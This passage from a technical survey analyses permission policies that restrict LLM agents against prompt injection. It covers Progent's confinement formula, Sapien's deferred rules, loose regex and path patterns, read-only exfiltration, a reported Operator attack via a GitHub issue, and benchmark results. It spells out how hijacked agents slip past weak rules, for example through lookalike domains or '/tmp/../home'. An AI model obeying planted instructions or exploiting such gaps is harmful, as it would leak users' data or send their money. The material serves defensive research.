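But it would also stop the payroll clerk. A ceiling for an agent with many users has to depend on who is asking, but Progent's rules only compare a tool call's arguments with values written into the rule. To let customers see only their own orders, the surrounding software would have to insert the customer's number into the rule at the start of each session. It should take that number from the login system, because a customer can claim any number in conversation.

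*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restricts agents that work through a web browser. Each website's developers define the available policies in advance, for example that the agent may check out only if the total is below a limit. A language model then selects the policies that suit the user's task and fills in values such as the limit. The model can choose badly, but it can't grant a permission that the developers didn't define. Meng and colleagues report that the best models select and fill in policies with over 94% accuracy in every category of task, but this figure doesn't distinguish choices that were too permissive from choices that were too strict.

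### What Progent's ceiling guarantees

Shi and colleagues state a formal guarantee for generic policies, but it doesn't follow from the procedure printed in their paper. Let G be the generic policy, P the generated policy, and A(P) the set of tool calls that P allows.

Progent checks a single policy in a fixed order. If a forbid rule matches the call, the enforcer blocks it and returns that rule's refusal. If no forbid rule matches but an allow rule does, the call goes ahead. If no rule matches at all, the enforcer returns a default refusal. G therefore divides all possible calls into three sets: the forbidden calls F(G), the allowed calls A(G) and the undecided calls U(G). (F and U are additions to the paper's notation.)

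Algorithm 4 in the paper combines the two policies:

1. Apply G to the call.
2. If the result is the default refusal, apply P instead and return its result.
3. Otherwise, return G's result.

The generated policy therefore decides every call that G leaves undecided, and the combined policy allows

A(G, P) = A(G) ∪ (U(G) ∩ A(P))

Shi and colleagues claim Generic Confinement, A(G, P) ⊆ A(G), meaning that the combination of G and P allows only calls that the generic policy G allows. An example contradicts this. Suppose G has one rule, which allows `read_email`, and P allows `send_email` to Alice. When the agent tries to email Alice, no rule in G matches, so the enforcer consults P and allows the call, which is therefore in A(G, P) but not in A(G).

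The procedure does guarantee that the combined policy never allows a call in F(G). Shi and colleagues state this correctly in words, and only their formula overstates it.

The formula in fact reverses what the procedure ensures. G's allow rules take effect before the enforcer looks at P, so A(G) is always a subset of A(G, P). The printed inclusion can therefore hold only if the two sets are equal, which means the generated policy makes no difference at all. An allow rule in a generic policy sets a minimum that every task receives, so a developer who wants a ceiling has to write forbid rules. (All of this is a check of the printed procedure, and the released code may behave differently.)

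Suppose a company wants no refund above $500. A developer could allow refunds up to that amount or forbid refunds above it. The two rules sound equivalent, but Algorithm 4 treats them differently:

| Refund the agent attempts | Generic rule allows refunds up to $500 | Generic rule forbids refunds above $500 |
|---|---|---|
| $40, and the generated policy allows it | Allowed | Allowed |
| $40, and the generated policy does not allow it | Allowed | Blocked |
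| $900, and the generated policy allows it | Allowed | Blocked |

With the allow rule, a hijacked agent could issue $40 refunds while summarizing an inbox, and a generated policy could still permit a $900 refund, but the forbid rule prevents both.

Progent also supports several layers of generic policy, ranked by priority. In the procedure printed in the paper, the first layer with a matching rule decides the call. If the company's layer allows a tool for every task, a user's lower-priority rule that forbids the same tool has no effect. A company that wants users to be able to protect their own folders must therefore make sure that no rule in its own layer matches calls to those folders.

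If implemented literally, the procedure can also let the generated policy decide a call that the developer meant to forbid. It treats a call as undecided when the result matches the default refusal, so it mistakes a forbidden call for an undecided one if the developer's forbid rule returns that same refusal. Recording whether a rule matched would avoid this.

An alternative is to run a call only if both policies allow it. The set of allowed calls would then be A(G) ∩ A(P), which satisfies the guarantee as printed. Google Cloud's engine combines its two checks in roughly this way, though a language model makes both judgements. However, the fixed policy must then list every call that any task might legitimately need, which is difficult for a general-purpose assistant.

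Progent's experiments don't test a ceiling in either form. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues simulated a user who takes no precautions by using a generic policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task and forbade nothing. The main run on ASB had no generic policy.

### Delegating requests

A delegating request leaves the choice of actions to another text. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a TODO list, for example, nobody can tell from the request alone which tools the agent will need. Conseca let the planted email trigger forwarding in only one task, which had a delegating request, and Tsai and Bagdasarian consider forwarding potentially appropriate there.

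A simple list of allowed tools handles delegation badly. Tiffany and colleagues describe an AgentDojo task in which the agent had to work through an emailed TODO list. The list-based policy blocked `send_email` because the user had not asked to send any emails, so the task failed when the TODO list called for a reply. Allowing every tool would have let the task succeed but removed the protection.

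Progent starts with a narrow policy and widens it later. For a similar request about an email from Alice, the first policy allows only a search for that email. After the agent reads the email, a model proposes rules for the tools the email mentions. These rules need the approver's consent because they expand the policy.

Sapien plans for the later rules when it writes the first policy, using what Tiffany and colleagues call deferred policy generation. For a request to do the tasks on the user's online TODO list, the policy is:

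`get_page(url=LIST)@todo . defer(gen_todo)`

Here `LIST` stands for the address that the user gave. The dot means "then", `@todo` saves the result of the call, and `defer` leaves a hole for rules that don't exist yet. The generator also writes `gen_todo`, a short Python function that returns an instruction to do the tasks, followed by the text of the page. The run then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent fetches the page, which is the only tool call the policy allows so far, and Sapien saves the result.
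2. The agent calls a special tool that tells Sapien to fill the hole.
3. Sapien runs `gen_todo` on the saved page and passes the resulting instruction to the policy generator, with the original policy as context.
4. The generator writes rules for the tasks, Sapien inserts them in place of the hole, and the agent continues.

Suppose the page lists two tasks, forwarding Acme's invoice to accounting and emailing Alice a summary of `notes.md`. The new rules allow at most two calls that change anything. The agent may forward to accounting only an Acme invoice that it has found, and may send Alice one email after reading the notes. The rules fix both recipients, so an injection in a later email can't redirect either message.

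The agent also doesn't influence the instruction that the generator receives. It triggers the step that fills the hole, but the instruction's text comes from the saved page and from a function that the generator wrote before the page was fetched. Judging by this design, a hijacked agent can't insert its own request into the policy at this point. The extra step is slow, averaging 74 to 196 seconds depending on the model.

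### When the page is not the user's prompt

Deferred generation gives the policy generator outside text, which Sapien otherwise forbids. Tiffany and colleagues defend the exception by arguing that a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a page delegates the specification to that page, as if its text were in the prompt. If the page contains an injection, the new rules will be wrong, just as a tampered prompt would make the first policy wrong. They add that an attacker who can edit the task list doesn't need an injection, because he can add a malicious task.

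They also argue that rules for the listed tasks are closer to what the user wants than permission to do anything after the page loads. This part of the argument is convincing because, if the list is honest, deferred generation protects the user against injections that the agent encounters later, while a policy that allows every tool does not.

The comparison with the prompt is weaker, because a prompt is trustworthy due to the user having written it, and a page may have other authors. The point about editing the list shows only that an attacker with access to the list has an easy job, not that the design is safe.

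Meng and colleagues describe a real attack on OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, that used a page of this kind. The user asked the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub. The project was public, so anyone could post an issue. The attacker's issue contained instructions to find the user's private email address on another site where the user was logged in and send it to a domain the attacker controlled. Sapien's generator would have to infer from the word "investigate" that the user wanted the agent to examine the issue, not follow its instructions. If it left a hole to be filled from the issue's text, the attacker's instructions would become the basis for the policy.

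A page can also change after the user last looked at it. If the user checked a shared list in the morning and gives the agent the task in the afternoon, the agent will follow whatever the list contains by then.

Task lists that combine several sources are harder still. A team's list has many authors, and some task applications add items from incoming emails or calendar invitations. In the published example, `gen_todo` copies the entire page into the instruction, so the policy generator receives the user's own items and any stranger's items as one text with equal authority.

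Sapien's language may allow a partial fix, though Tiffany and colleagues don't propose it. `gen_todo` is ordinary Python, so it could select only the items the user wrote and compose the instruction from those. The generator would write this filter before the agent fetched the list, so hostile text on the page couldn't change it. The fix would need a tool that returns each item's author as a separate, reliable field, which a plain web page usually lacks.

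Even a reliable author field may not be enough, because a legitimate sender can claim authority that the user never gave. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) includes pairs of harmless and hostile test emails. For one pair, the user asks the assistant to handle the scheduling emails for a workshop and to send confirmations if everything is ready. In the harmless email, the sender invites the assistant to confirm. The hostile version differs in a single clause, which falsely states that the assistant already has approval to act. The assistant has to recognize whether its authority comes from the user or from the email. An enforcer that checks only tool names and arguments would probably see the same reply to the same address in both cases.

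In their security evaluation, Tiffany and colleagues assume that a hole filled from text an attacker can influence allows every tool call, and they count the attack as successful. They don't rely on the comparison with the prompt to stop it. This seems the right way to judge Sapien's protection for a list that strangers can edit. A fixed limit on what the deferred rules can allow would still reduce the damage, but the published design doesn't include one, so a developer would have to remove dangerous tools beforehand or add a confirmation step.

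## Generated rules that allow too much

Even when the user's request is clear and no hostile text has reached the generator, the model can write rules that allow the attacker's call along with the legitimate ones. Some of these mistakes are a few characters long.

### Patterns that match too much

Conseca's prototype restricts arguments with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the strings a rule accepts. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's rule for answering urgent work email, a pattern only has to occur somewhere in the sender, recipient or subject.

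The name "malice" contains "alice", so a sender called malice passes. The recipient pattern is more dangerous. An address at `work.com.evil.example` contains `@work.com`, and whoever owns `evil.example` can create that subdomain and receive mail there. No condition covers the body of the message. A hijacked agent could therefore copy the user's mail into the body, put "urgent" in the subject and send it to the attacker, all under a rule that was supposed to keep mail among colleagues. (This follows from the printed conditions and is not a reported attack. The prototype's mail tool only moved messages between home directories on one machine.)

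Rules for file paths have a similar problem. The paper's example rule for tidying files lets the delete command `rm` act on anything that matches `/tmp/.*`. Two dots in a path mean the parent directory, so `/tmp/../home` matches the rule but refers to `/home`, where users keep their files.

| Pattern | Intended meaning | Also accepts | Safer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `alice` | The user Alice | `malice` | Compare the whole name |
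| `@work\.com` | Addresses at the company | `eve@work.com.evil.example` | Compare the whole address with a list |
| `/tmp/.*` | Temporary files | `/tmp/../home` | Work out the real path, then compare |

The generator may have written its patterns for a function that compares them with the whole string. It wrote the subject condition as `.*urgent.*`, and the wildcards at either end are useful only in that kind of comparison, since they do nothing in a search. If so, the pattern `alice` was meant to match only Alice, and a developer could fix the name rule by having the enforcer call `re.fullmatch`, which compares whole strings, without changing anything the model writes.

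Some unsafe values still pass whole-string matching. For example, `/tmp/../home` matches `/tmp/.*`. If the mail tool accepts several recipients in one field, a list that starts with the attacker's address and ends with a colleague's will match `.*@work\.com`.

Tsai and Bagdasarian know that regular expressions are awkward and suggest a simpler language with tests such as prefix, suffix and equality. That would help with names, but the bad path also begins with `/tmp/`, so a prefix test would accept it. They also state that their enforcer relies on the agent supplying arguments in the right order, with optional ones last. If a tool accepts an optional argument earlier, every later pattern checks the wrong value.

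### Whole tools and read-only defaults

Many rules don't check the arguments of tool calls. The simplest policy is an allowlist, which names the tools the agent may use for the whole task. For the request to refund last week's sender, the strictest allowlist contains `list_transactions` and `send_money`. It stops the agent from sending emails, but it lets a hijacked agent send any sum to any account.

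Overly permissive rules do the most damage when a tool's argument is itself a program. Tiffany and colleagues point out that no condition on the argument of a tool like `run_python(source)` can establish whether arbitrary code does what the user wanted. In their Toolathlon tests, they removed the benchmark's Python tool, the broadest one, from every agent and required Sapien's policies to restrict the commands that the terminal tool could run. Their results therefore apply only to agents without the Python tool.

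Generators also allow read-only tools freely. A model that hasn't been given the user's data can't predict what the agent will need to look up, and a missing read tool can stop the task. Sapien's generator makes a second model call to review its draft against a checklist, which includes whether the policy permits the read-only tools the task needs.

A read-only tool can leak data even though it changes nothing. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can carry data. A hijacked agent can append a line from the user's mail to an address on the attacker's server. The attacker can then find the line in the server's log, whatever page the agent gets back. The invented inbox policy in the first section would have permitted this leak if it had allowed all read-only tools, including a web fetcher.

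A developer could sort tools by where their requests go instead of by whether they change anything. Searching the user's own mailbox sends nothing to a stranger, but fetching a web address that the agent chose can send data to one. The order of calls also matters, and a rule that examines each call on its own can't account for it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which describes a system that vets tools and then checks their use, gives the example of network access that may suit a weather query but becomes unsafe after the agent has read sensitive local data.

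### Sapien's rules for sequences of calls

Sapien's rules can, because a Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls. Here is an illustrative policy, with invented tool and field names, for the request "Pay my Acme invoice", which Tiffany and colleagues use as an example.

```
list_invoices@inv . send_money(to="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(is_due))

def is_due(amount):
    return any(i["vendor"] == "Acme" and i["amount"] == amount
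               for i in inv.result)
```

The agent must first call `list_invoices`, and Sapien saves the result as `inv`. The agent may then make one payment. The recipient must be the literal text "Acme", and the amount must pass `is_due`, a Python predicate (a function that returns true or false) that searches the saved invoices for an Acme bill of exactly that amount.

The policy makes the agent read the invoices before paying. Its literal recipient and its predicate prevent the agent from paying another vendor or an invented amount. An allowlist with the same two tools would permit all three kinds of wrong payment.

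The enforcer allows a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. Other symbols let a policy allow a choice between calls, repeated calls, or two jobs interleaved in any order. A policy can also leave a hole for later rules, as in the TODO-list example. Where code can't check a property, a predicate can use a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question. The generator is instructed to prefer code, and its policies led to about 0.6 such questions per AgentDojo task and one per Toolathlon task.

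Interleaving makes the enforcer's work harder, because it can't always tell which job a call belongs to. Suppose the user wants Acme's invoice forwarded to accounting and a question from Bob answered. Each job consists of a search followed by one action, and the policy doesn't restrict the wording of searches, so the enforcer proceeds like this:

1. The agent searches for "Bob". The search could belong to either job, so the enforcer keeps both possibilities open.
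2. The agent searches for "Acme". There are still two possibilities, with the two searches assigned to the jobs in opposite ways.
3. The agent asks to forward message 9. The predicate requires an Acme invoice from the search assigned to that job. Only one assignment satisfies it, so the enforcer allows the call and drops the other assignment.
4. The agent asks to reply to message 7, and the enforcer checks this against the results of the search for Bob.

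The agent can therefore work in whatever order it likes, while each action stays tied to data that it really found.

Even in this language, a careless rule can allow too much, because the policy doesn't constrain arguments it doesn't mention. If the payment tool had a separate `account` field, the invoice policy above would require the name "Acme" but let a hijacked agent choose the account. If `is_due` compared only the amounts and not the vendors, the agent could pay Acme the amount owed to another vendor.

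### Testing a policy against a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues measure how often generated policies leave such gaps using the worst-case test from the first section, in which the attacker already controls the agent. They trust a model only when it writes the first policy and when it fills a deferred hole from text the attacker couldn't influence. They assume that a model answers every yes-or-no question the way the attacker wants.

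For each pair of user task and attacker goal, three automated checks settle what they can:

- If the policy forbids a tool that the attack can't do without, the attack fails. The researchers marked the necessary tools for each goal.
- AgentDojo supplies a working sequence of calls for each of its attacker goals. If the policy admits that sequence, the attack succeeds.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence that works. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.

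The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. A working sequence proves that the policy has a hole, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it has none, so the number of attacks "ruled out" depends partly on the researchers' marking and judgement.

One evaluation compared Sapien with allowlists that a model generated for each task. The table gives the share of attacks that each model's policies ruled out.

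| Model | AgentDojo, 949 attacks: allowlist | AgentDojo: Sapien | Toolathlon, 40 attacks: allowlist | Toolathlon: Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

The researchers ran all 212 Toolathlon attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash because of the cost. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of them, and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%.

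The allowlists do well on AgentDojo because attacks there often need a tool that the user's task doesn't. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use the task's own tools and data, and a list of allowed tool names stops only about a third of them. An attacker who can choose a goal would presumably also pick one that needs only the task's tools and data, so the Toolathlon figures are the better guide to a determined attack.

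The differences between models are harder to interpret. The gap between Sonnet at 62.5% and Opus at 85.0% is nine of the 40 Toolathlon attacks. The allowlist is also a weak stand-in for Conseca, whose rules restrict arguments as well as tool names. The allowlist came from a single model call, without the second call that Sapien's generator uses to correct its draft.

### The attacks that remain

Pattern errors account for very little of what got past Sapien on AgentDojo. From the published rates, 223 attacks succeeded across the four models, out of 3,796 attempts. Tiffany and colleagues sort them into three groups, and their percentages correspond to 183 semantic attacks, 36 that exploited permissive reading and 4 that exploited an imprecise rule. (The counts are arithmetic from the paper's percentages.)

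In a semantic attack, the agent's tool call looks right, but the meaning of what it writes is harmful. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to work out a walking route across a campus and save it in a file. The attacker's goal is to send the student through dangerous construction zones. The tool and the file name are what the user's task needs, and only the route is wrong. Sapien either leaves such content unconstrained or asks a model about it, and the worst-case test assumes that an attacker can fool that model. The semantic group also includes the cases where the user told the agent to take its task from text the attacker controlled.

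One AgentDojo goal accounts for 36% of successful attacks on that benchmark. The goal is only to make the agent output a certain sentence in its final answer, which no policy on tool calls can prevent.

One imprecise rule on AgentDojo matched a web address too loosely. Another specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but did not restrict the new recipient. In a third, the generator got a parameter's name wrong, which left the real parameter unrestricted.

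Such errors made up 16% of the successes on Toolathlon, or 12 of 75 if the figure refers to the full run. Often the rule named a GitHub repository or a parent directory instead of a single file, so the attacker could change the other files there. Toolathlon's tasks are longer and involve far more tools, so the generator has more chances to write a vague rule.

All the cases in the permissive-reading group came from AgentDojo, where one attack goal is just to make the agent visit an address the attacker chose. Tiffany and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that a developer can tune, since tighter rules on reading would stop the attack but might break tasks that need pages nobody anticipated. Their count also leaves out slower leaks, in which a hijacked agent passes information through the timing or order of permitted calls. Sapien doesn't try to prevent these leaks.

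### Why tighter rules break tasks

Narrower rules would allow less, but they can block the user's own task, as the policy that insisted on "London Luxury Hotel" did. A looser rule could accept any name that shares some words with the request. It would have allowed the booking, but it would also have allowed any other hotel with "London" in its name, repeating the mistake that let "malice" pass for "alice".

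Models can also answer narrow questions too literally. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked to change a rent "standing order", and the model refused the update because the environment had stored the order as a one-time payment.

Sapien reduced task completion only slightly overall in Tiffany and colleagues' tests. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On the 20-task Toolathlon sample, they completed 43 of 80 runs, against 45 without a policy. Allowlists did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon overall. A generator that can only allow or deny a whole tool often denies sensitive tools, whereas Sapien's generator can permit a sensitive tool for one file or one recipient.

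Whether an agent recovers from a refusal depends on what the enforcer refused. On the full Toolathlon suite, Sapien blocked 233 calls, and the agent recovered from 84% of these refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but an allowed call followed only 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. The blocked call there was usually the payment or email that the task required, which had no substitute.

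To help the agent recover, a refusal names the failed predicate and prints its source code. A hijacked agent gets the same explanation, so it can immediately see any loose pattern in the predicate. This seems to be an accepted risk in Sapien, since its worst-case test gives the attacker the policy from the start.

More precise policies also take longer to write. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on Toolathlon, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds per task to write its policy, compared with 28 seconds for an allowlist.

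### Checking a policy before it takes effect

A schema check is the easiest safeguard. Each tool's schema lists its parameters and their types, so ordinary code can reject a rule that mentions a parameter the tool doesn't have. Tiffany and colleagues note that this would have caught their misnamed parameter. The same code could also list every argument that a rule leaves unrestricted on a tool that sends, pays or deletes, and require the generator to justify each one. This last check is a suggestion and not part of the published design.

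A schema check relies on the tool's documentation, which may be false. Ravindran and Deochake examine the tool itself before an agent may use it, comparing its description with the system calls it makes and its effects in a mock run. They tested eight benign tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. Their logic-based rules classified 88% correctly, though sixteen tools are too few to give much confidence in that figure. Adding source code analysis exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to reject more harmless tools.

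#### Formal analysis in Amazon's service

Formal analysis can find overly broad policies that a schema check misses. AWS says its AgentCore service translates English rules into the policy language Cedar and validates the resulting policies against the tool schema. The service then uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions that can never be met.

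Such analysis generally turns the rule into a logical formula and has a solver look for a request that the rule would refuse. If no such request exists, the rule permits everything. The solver can't detect that a $500 limit should have been $50, because the formula doesn't contain the intended limit. It would also accept `/tmp/.*`, which does restrict strings, unless someone encodes that the operating system treats `..` as the parent directory.

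The analysis depends on keeping the policy language simple. AWS argues on its security blog that policies must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and says it chose Cedar partly because it suits automated reasoning. Sapien's designers note that languages built for analysis usually restrict conditions on data to simple comparisons, so they let the generator write arbitrary Python instead. This allows rules like `is_due`, but it means they can't expect a solver to check every policy before the agent starts.

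Amazon has since moved some way towards Sapien's kind of rule. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* announces that, in addition to the earlier limits on tool parameters, users can now write English rules about the order of an agent's calls and rules that have a separate service judge the meaning of free text.

Developers can also test a policy on real traffic. According to AWS, its log-only mode evaluates each request and records the decision without enforcing it. This is a good way to find rules that are too strict, since the log shows which legitimate calls the policy would have refused. It is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, because ordinary traffic rarely contains the calls an attacker would make.

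#### Testing and refinement in ActGov

A developer has to supply attacks to find loose rules. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines attack examples with a solver. Its system applies rules to a set of records about each proposed call rather than to the raw arguments. Each record has a few possible values, and the records include whether the call sends data out, whether the task permits the tool, and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. Ordinary code fills in some of the records, and a model classifies the others.

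A language model drafts the rules before deployment. Some prohibit things outright for every task, and others require a condition such as the user's approval. A further layer limits each task to the tools that the user's request needs. The solver, called Z3, then looks for a counterexample to each security requirement:

∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a possible combination of records, v is the verdict (allow or deny), P describes how the policy decides, and A is the requirement. Suppose A prohibits outgoing calls whose arguments came from untrusted text. The solver searches for a combination in which the policy allows such a call. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. The policy can be deployed only after the solver has proved, for every requirement, that no combination violates it.

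The model also learns from recorded runs. Harmless tasks that the policy blocked indicate that some rules are too strict, and successful attacks indicate that rules are missing. Its instructions let it use evidence from attacks only to tighten the policy, and they forbid rules that name a particular test case. After the last round, administrators review the rules, and the system then freezes them.

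The proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down, and it does not establish that the records it relies on are accurate. If the code that fills in the records classifies `/tmp/../home` as a temporary path, the solver will not detect the error. The guarantee would also fail if a model read hostile text and misjudged where an argument came from, much as VeriGuard's would fail if its extracting model were misled.

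Zhang and colleagues tested the result on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks in which some third-party instructions are legitimate. GPT-5.5 drafted the main policies over ten rounds, with human review. The table gives the results for an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro.

| Policy | AgentDyn: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: attack success |
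|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| Refined on the same benchmark | 60.0% | 0.7% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| Refined on the other benchmark | 10.0% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

On unfamiliar work, shown in the bottom row, the rules still stopped every attack but also stopped most of what the user wanted. Testing on known tasks evidently produces a policy that fits those tasks and stays safe on others by refusing anything unfamiliar, which makes it nearly useless there.

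Even the middle row may overstate how well the method works. Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs of task and attack between training and testing, and the AgentDyn utility scores are consistent with a count out of all 60 tasks. The policy-writing model had therefore probably seen the same user tasks in training, paired with other attacks. The attack rates can't be compared with Sapien's worst-case figures, because they come from planted injections, which this agent mostly ignored even without a policy.

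Human review and a strong drafting model both seem to help, mostly by letting the agent complete more tasks. When a fully automatic five-round process replaced the main process, the agent completed 53.3% of AgentDyn tasks with policies drafted by DeepSeek-v4-pro, and 31.7% and 28.3% with policies from two other models. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% in every case, so the weaker models tended to write policies that were too strict.

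#### Checks quick enough for a single request

Ten rounds of refinement make sense for a policy that will govern an agent for months, but less so for one written for a single request, which may last a few minutes. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest generating and validating policies in advance and reusing them for similar tasks. Tiffany and colleagues also propose reusable templates, but for speed. A person or a solver could check a template once, and the generator would then only fill in a recipient or a file name.

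When rules are new each time, a quick test with near misses would catch many of the errors in the first table. This is a suggestion, not a published method. Before the agent starts, ordinary code would take each value the policy accepts and alter it slightly, for example by adding another domain to an address, inserting two dots into a path or raising a payment by a cent. It would then submit the altered calls to the enforcer and send the rule back to the generator if any of them passed. Sapien's deterministic checks take less than a millisecond each, so hundreds of them would add little time to a process that already takes minutes.

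## Policy updates during a task

Testing a rule with near misses can only check the policy that exists when the agent starts. In Progent, a model also rewrites the policy while the agent works, so it can replace good rules with bad ones during the task.

### Why the first policy isn't enough

In Progent's published example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice requests. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email requires a Slack message, which could not be predicted from the user's request, so the policy has to allow more after the agent has read the email.

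Updates can also tighten rules. Shi and colleagues describe a banking agent that has to pay Apple but doesn't know Apple's account number at the start, so the first policy must let it pay any account. Once the tool `get_recipient` returns the number, an update can restrict `send_money` to that account.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also built a defence, *DRIFT*, that revises its rules during a task. They compared fixed and updatable rules on AgentDojo. The two did about equally well on tasks of one or two steps. On tasks of three or more steps, the success rate fell sharply with fixed rules but stayed stable with updatable ones.

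Honest and hostile reasons to widen a policy are hard to tell apart because they reach the agent in the same way. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent collects employees' hobbies from Slack for the company website. One employee has posted a link to a blog, and the policy has to allow the new address when the agent decides to read it. An attacker who can post in the Slack channel can also post a link. The two links differ only in whether the user would want the agent to open them, and a Slack message doesn't show that.

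Updating an agent's policy during a task keeps the agent useful but also lets outside data influence the policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, calls this a "security paradox" but still supports updates. It also argues that a system needs a learned model in at least one of its security checks, though it concedes that an injection can fool such a model.

A stricter design would forbid widening altogether. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions over time, describes a system by Zhu and Wang that turns the user's stated intent into a session policy that can only reduce what the agent's tool calls may do. An attacker can't use this policy to gain permissions, but the agent also can't send Alice's Slack message unless the initial policy allowed it. Progent permits widening, but only after a check.

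### Progent's rules

A Progent rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids calls to it, and gives conditions on the arguments. This illustrative rule allows payments of up to $100 to account A:

```
allow send_money when { recipient == "A" and amount <= 100 }
```

A condition can compare values, look for a value in a list, check a list's length, or match text against a regular expression. The policy writer can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule can also have a fallback for calls the enforcer refuses. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent a message with the reason for the refusal. Shi and colleagues mostly use the message, which also includes the user's task and a request to try other tools or arguments.

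The rules are written in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what structured data may contain. Models work well with this format because they already use it for tool calls.

Unlike Sapien's policy language, Progent's can't limit how many times the agent makes a call or require one call to come before another. In exchange, its conditions are simple enough for a solver to analyse. The August 2025 version used Z3, the solver that ActGov also uses, to warn policy writers when two rules for the same tool overlapped. The current version also uses a solver to compare the old policy with each update.

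### One update, step by step

For Alice's email, an update proceeds as follows:

1. The agent opens the email. The enforcer allows the call, and the tool returns the text.
2. One model call, the update check, receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the agent's latest tool call, but not the result of that call. It decides whether the result could make an update necessary.
3. If so, another model call, the rewrite, receives the same information plus the tool result and the current policy. It writes a candidate policy that allows the Slack message.
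4. The solver compares the candidate with the current policy.
5. A narrowing takes effect immediately, while an expansion goes to the approver.

The rewrite can change only the rules for the task. It can't alter the generic policy that a developer or user wrote beforehand.

Shi and colleagues withhold the tool result from the update check so that an injection in it can't influence the decision to update. But the injection can still reach the rewrite when an update is justified. For Alice's email, the check should approve an update, since opening a TODO email is the kind of call that changes what the task needs. The rewrite then takes the whole email as input, including any injection. An attacker who plants text where the user's task will lead the agent therefore doesn't have to mislead the check. The check does keep results unrelated to the task out of the rewrite.

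The tool call that the update check reads may also contain hostile text. If an earlier injection has hijacked the agent, the attacker chooses the next call and its arguments. He could have the agent search for a phrase that is really a message to the update check. Even an honest agent copies titles and web addresses from what it reads into its next call. (This is an inference from the design. The August 2025 paper says that the check runs without exposure to potentially malicious input, which is true only of the latest result.)

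Misleading the update check does limited harm because the check only outputs yes or no. If it wrongly outputs yes, the rewrite that follows can still leave the policy unchanged. Wrongly outputting no keeps the current rules, which hurts the user if the task needs wider ones.

The security of an update depends on how the model rewrites the policy. In the prompt printed in their August 2025 paper, Shi and colleagues instruct the model to look for complete identifiers, such as account numbers and email addresses, in the benign part of the tool result, and to allow all of them if it finds several. For web addresses, it may use a pattern that accepts other pages on the same site. These instructions suit honest data, since a rule for a meeting with three participants needs three addresses. But if the model mistakes an attacker's address for a benign one, it adds that address to the policy too.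 The model therefore has to separate the user's business from planted instructions, which is the same judgement that a hijacked agent has already got wrong.

### Comparing the old policy with the new one

A(P) is again the set of tool calls that policy P allows, and calls with different arguments count as different calls. In this notation, a candidate P′ is a narrowing of P if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. These sets can be infinite, since an email body can contain any text, so the solver can't compare them call by call. It looks for a counterexample, a call that the candidate allows and the current policy doesn't:

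∃ t, x : allow_P′(t, x) ∧ ¬allow_P(t, x)

Here t is a tool and x stands for its arguments. The formula allow_P(t, x) is true if x meets the conditions of at least one allow rule for that tool and of no forbid rule:

allow_P(t, x) = (a₁(x) ∨ … ∨ aₘ(x)) ∧ ¬(f₁(x) ∨ … ∨ fₖ(x))

Each a is the condition of an allow rule, and each f is the condition of a forbid rule. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the update is a narrowing. If it finds one, the update is an expansion, and the counterexample is a concrete call that the update would newly permit. (The notation is simplified.)

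Suppose the current policy consists only of the rule that allows up to $100 to account A.

| Candidate policy | A call that only the candidate allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 to account A | None | Narrowing |
| Up to $10 to account B | $10 to B | Expansion |
| Up to $100 to account A or B | $100 to B | Expansion |
| Up to $50 to account A, and emails to Alice | Any email to Alice | Expansion |

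For the $50 limit, the solver needs a payment that satisfies

recipient = A ∧ amount ≤ 50 ∧ ¬(recipient = A ∧ amount ≤ 100)

Any payment to A of at most $50 is also a payment to A of at most $100, so no values satisfy the formula. For account B, the query is

recipient = B ∧ amount ≤ 10 ∧ ¬(recipient = A ∧ amount ≤ 100)

and a payment of $10 to B satisfies it. In whole dollars, the old rule allows 100 different payments and the new one only ten. The change is still an expansion, because the old rule allowed none of those ten. A test that compared the number of allowed calls, or the largest possible loss, would approve exactly the change that a thief wants.

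In their overview, Shi and colleagues describe an expansion as a strictly larger set of allowed calls. Replacing account A with account B would not fit that description, since neither set of allowed calls contains the other, but their formal definition counts it as an expansion.

The solver may also time out, especially when rules contain complicated regular expressions. The safe response is to treat the update as an expansion and send it to the approver.

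### Monotonic confinement

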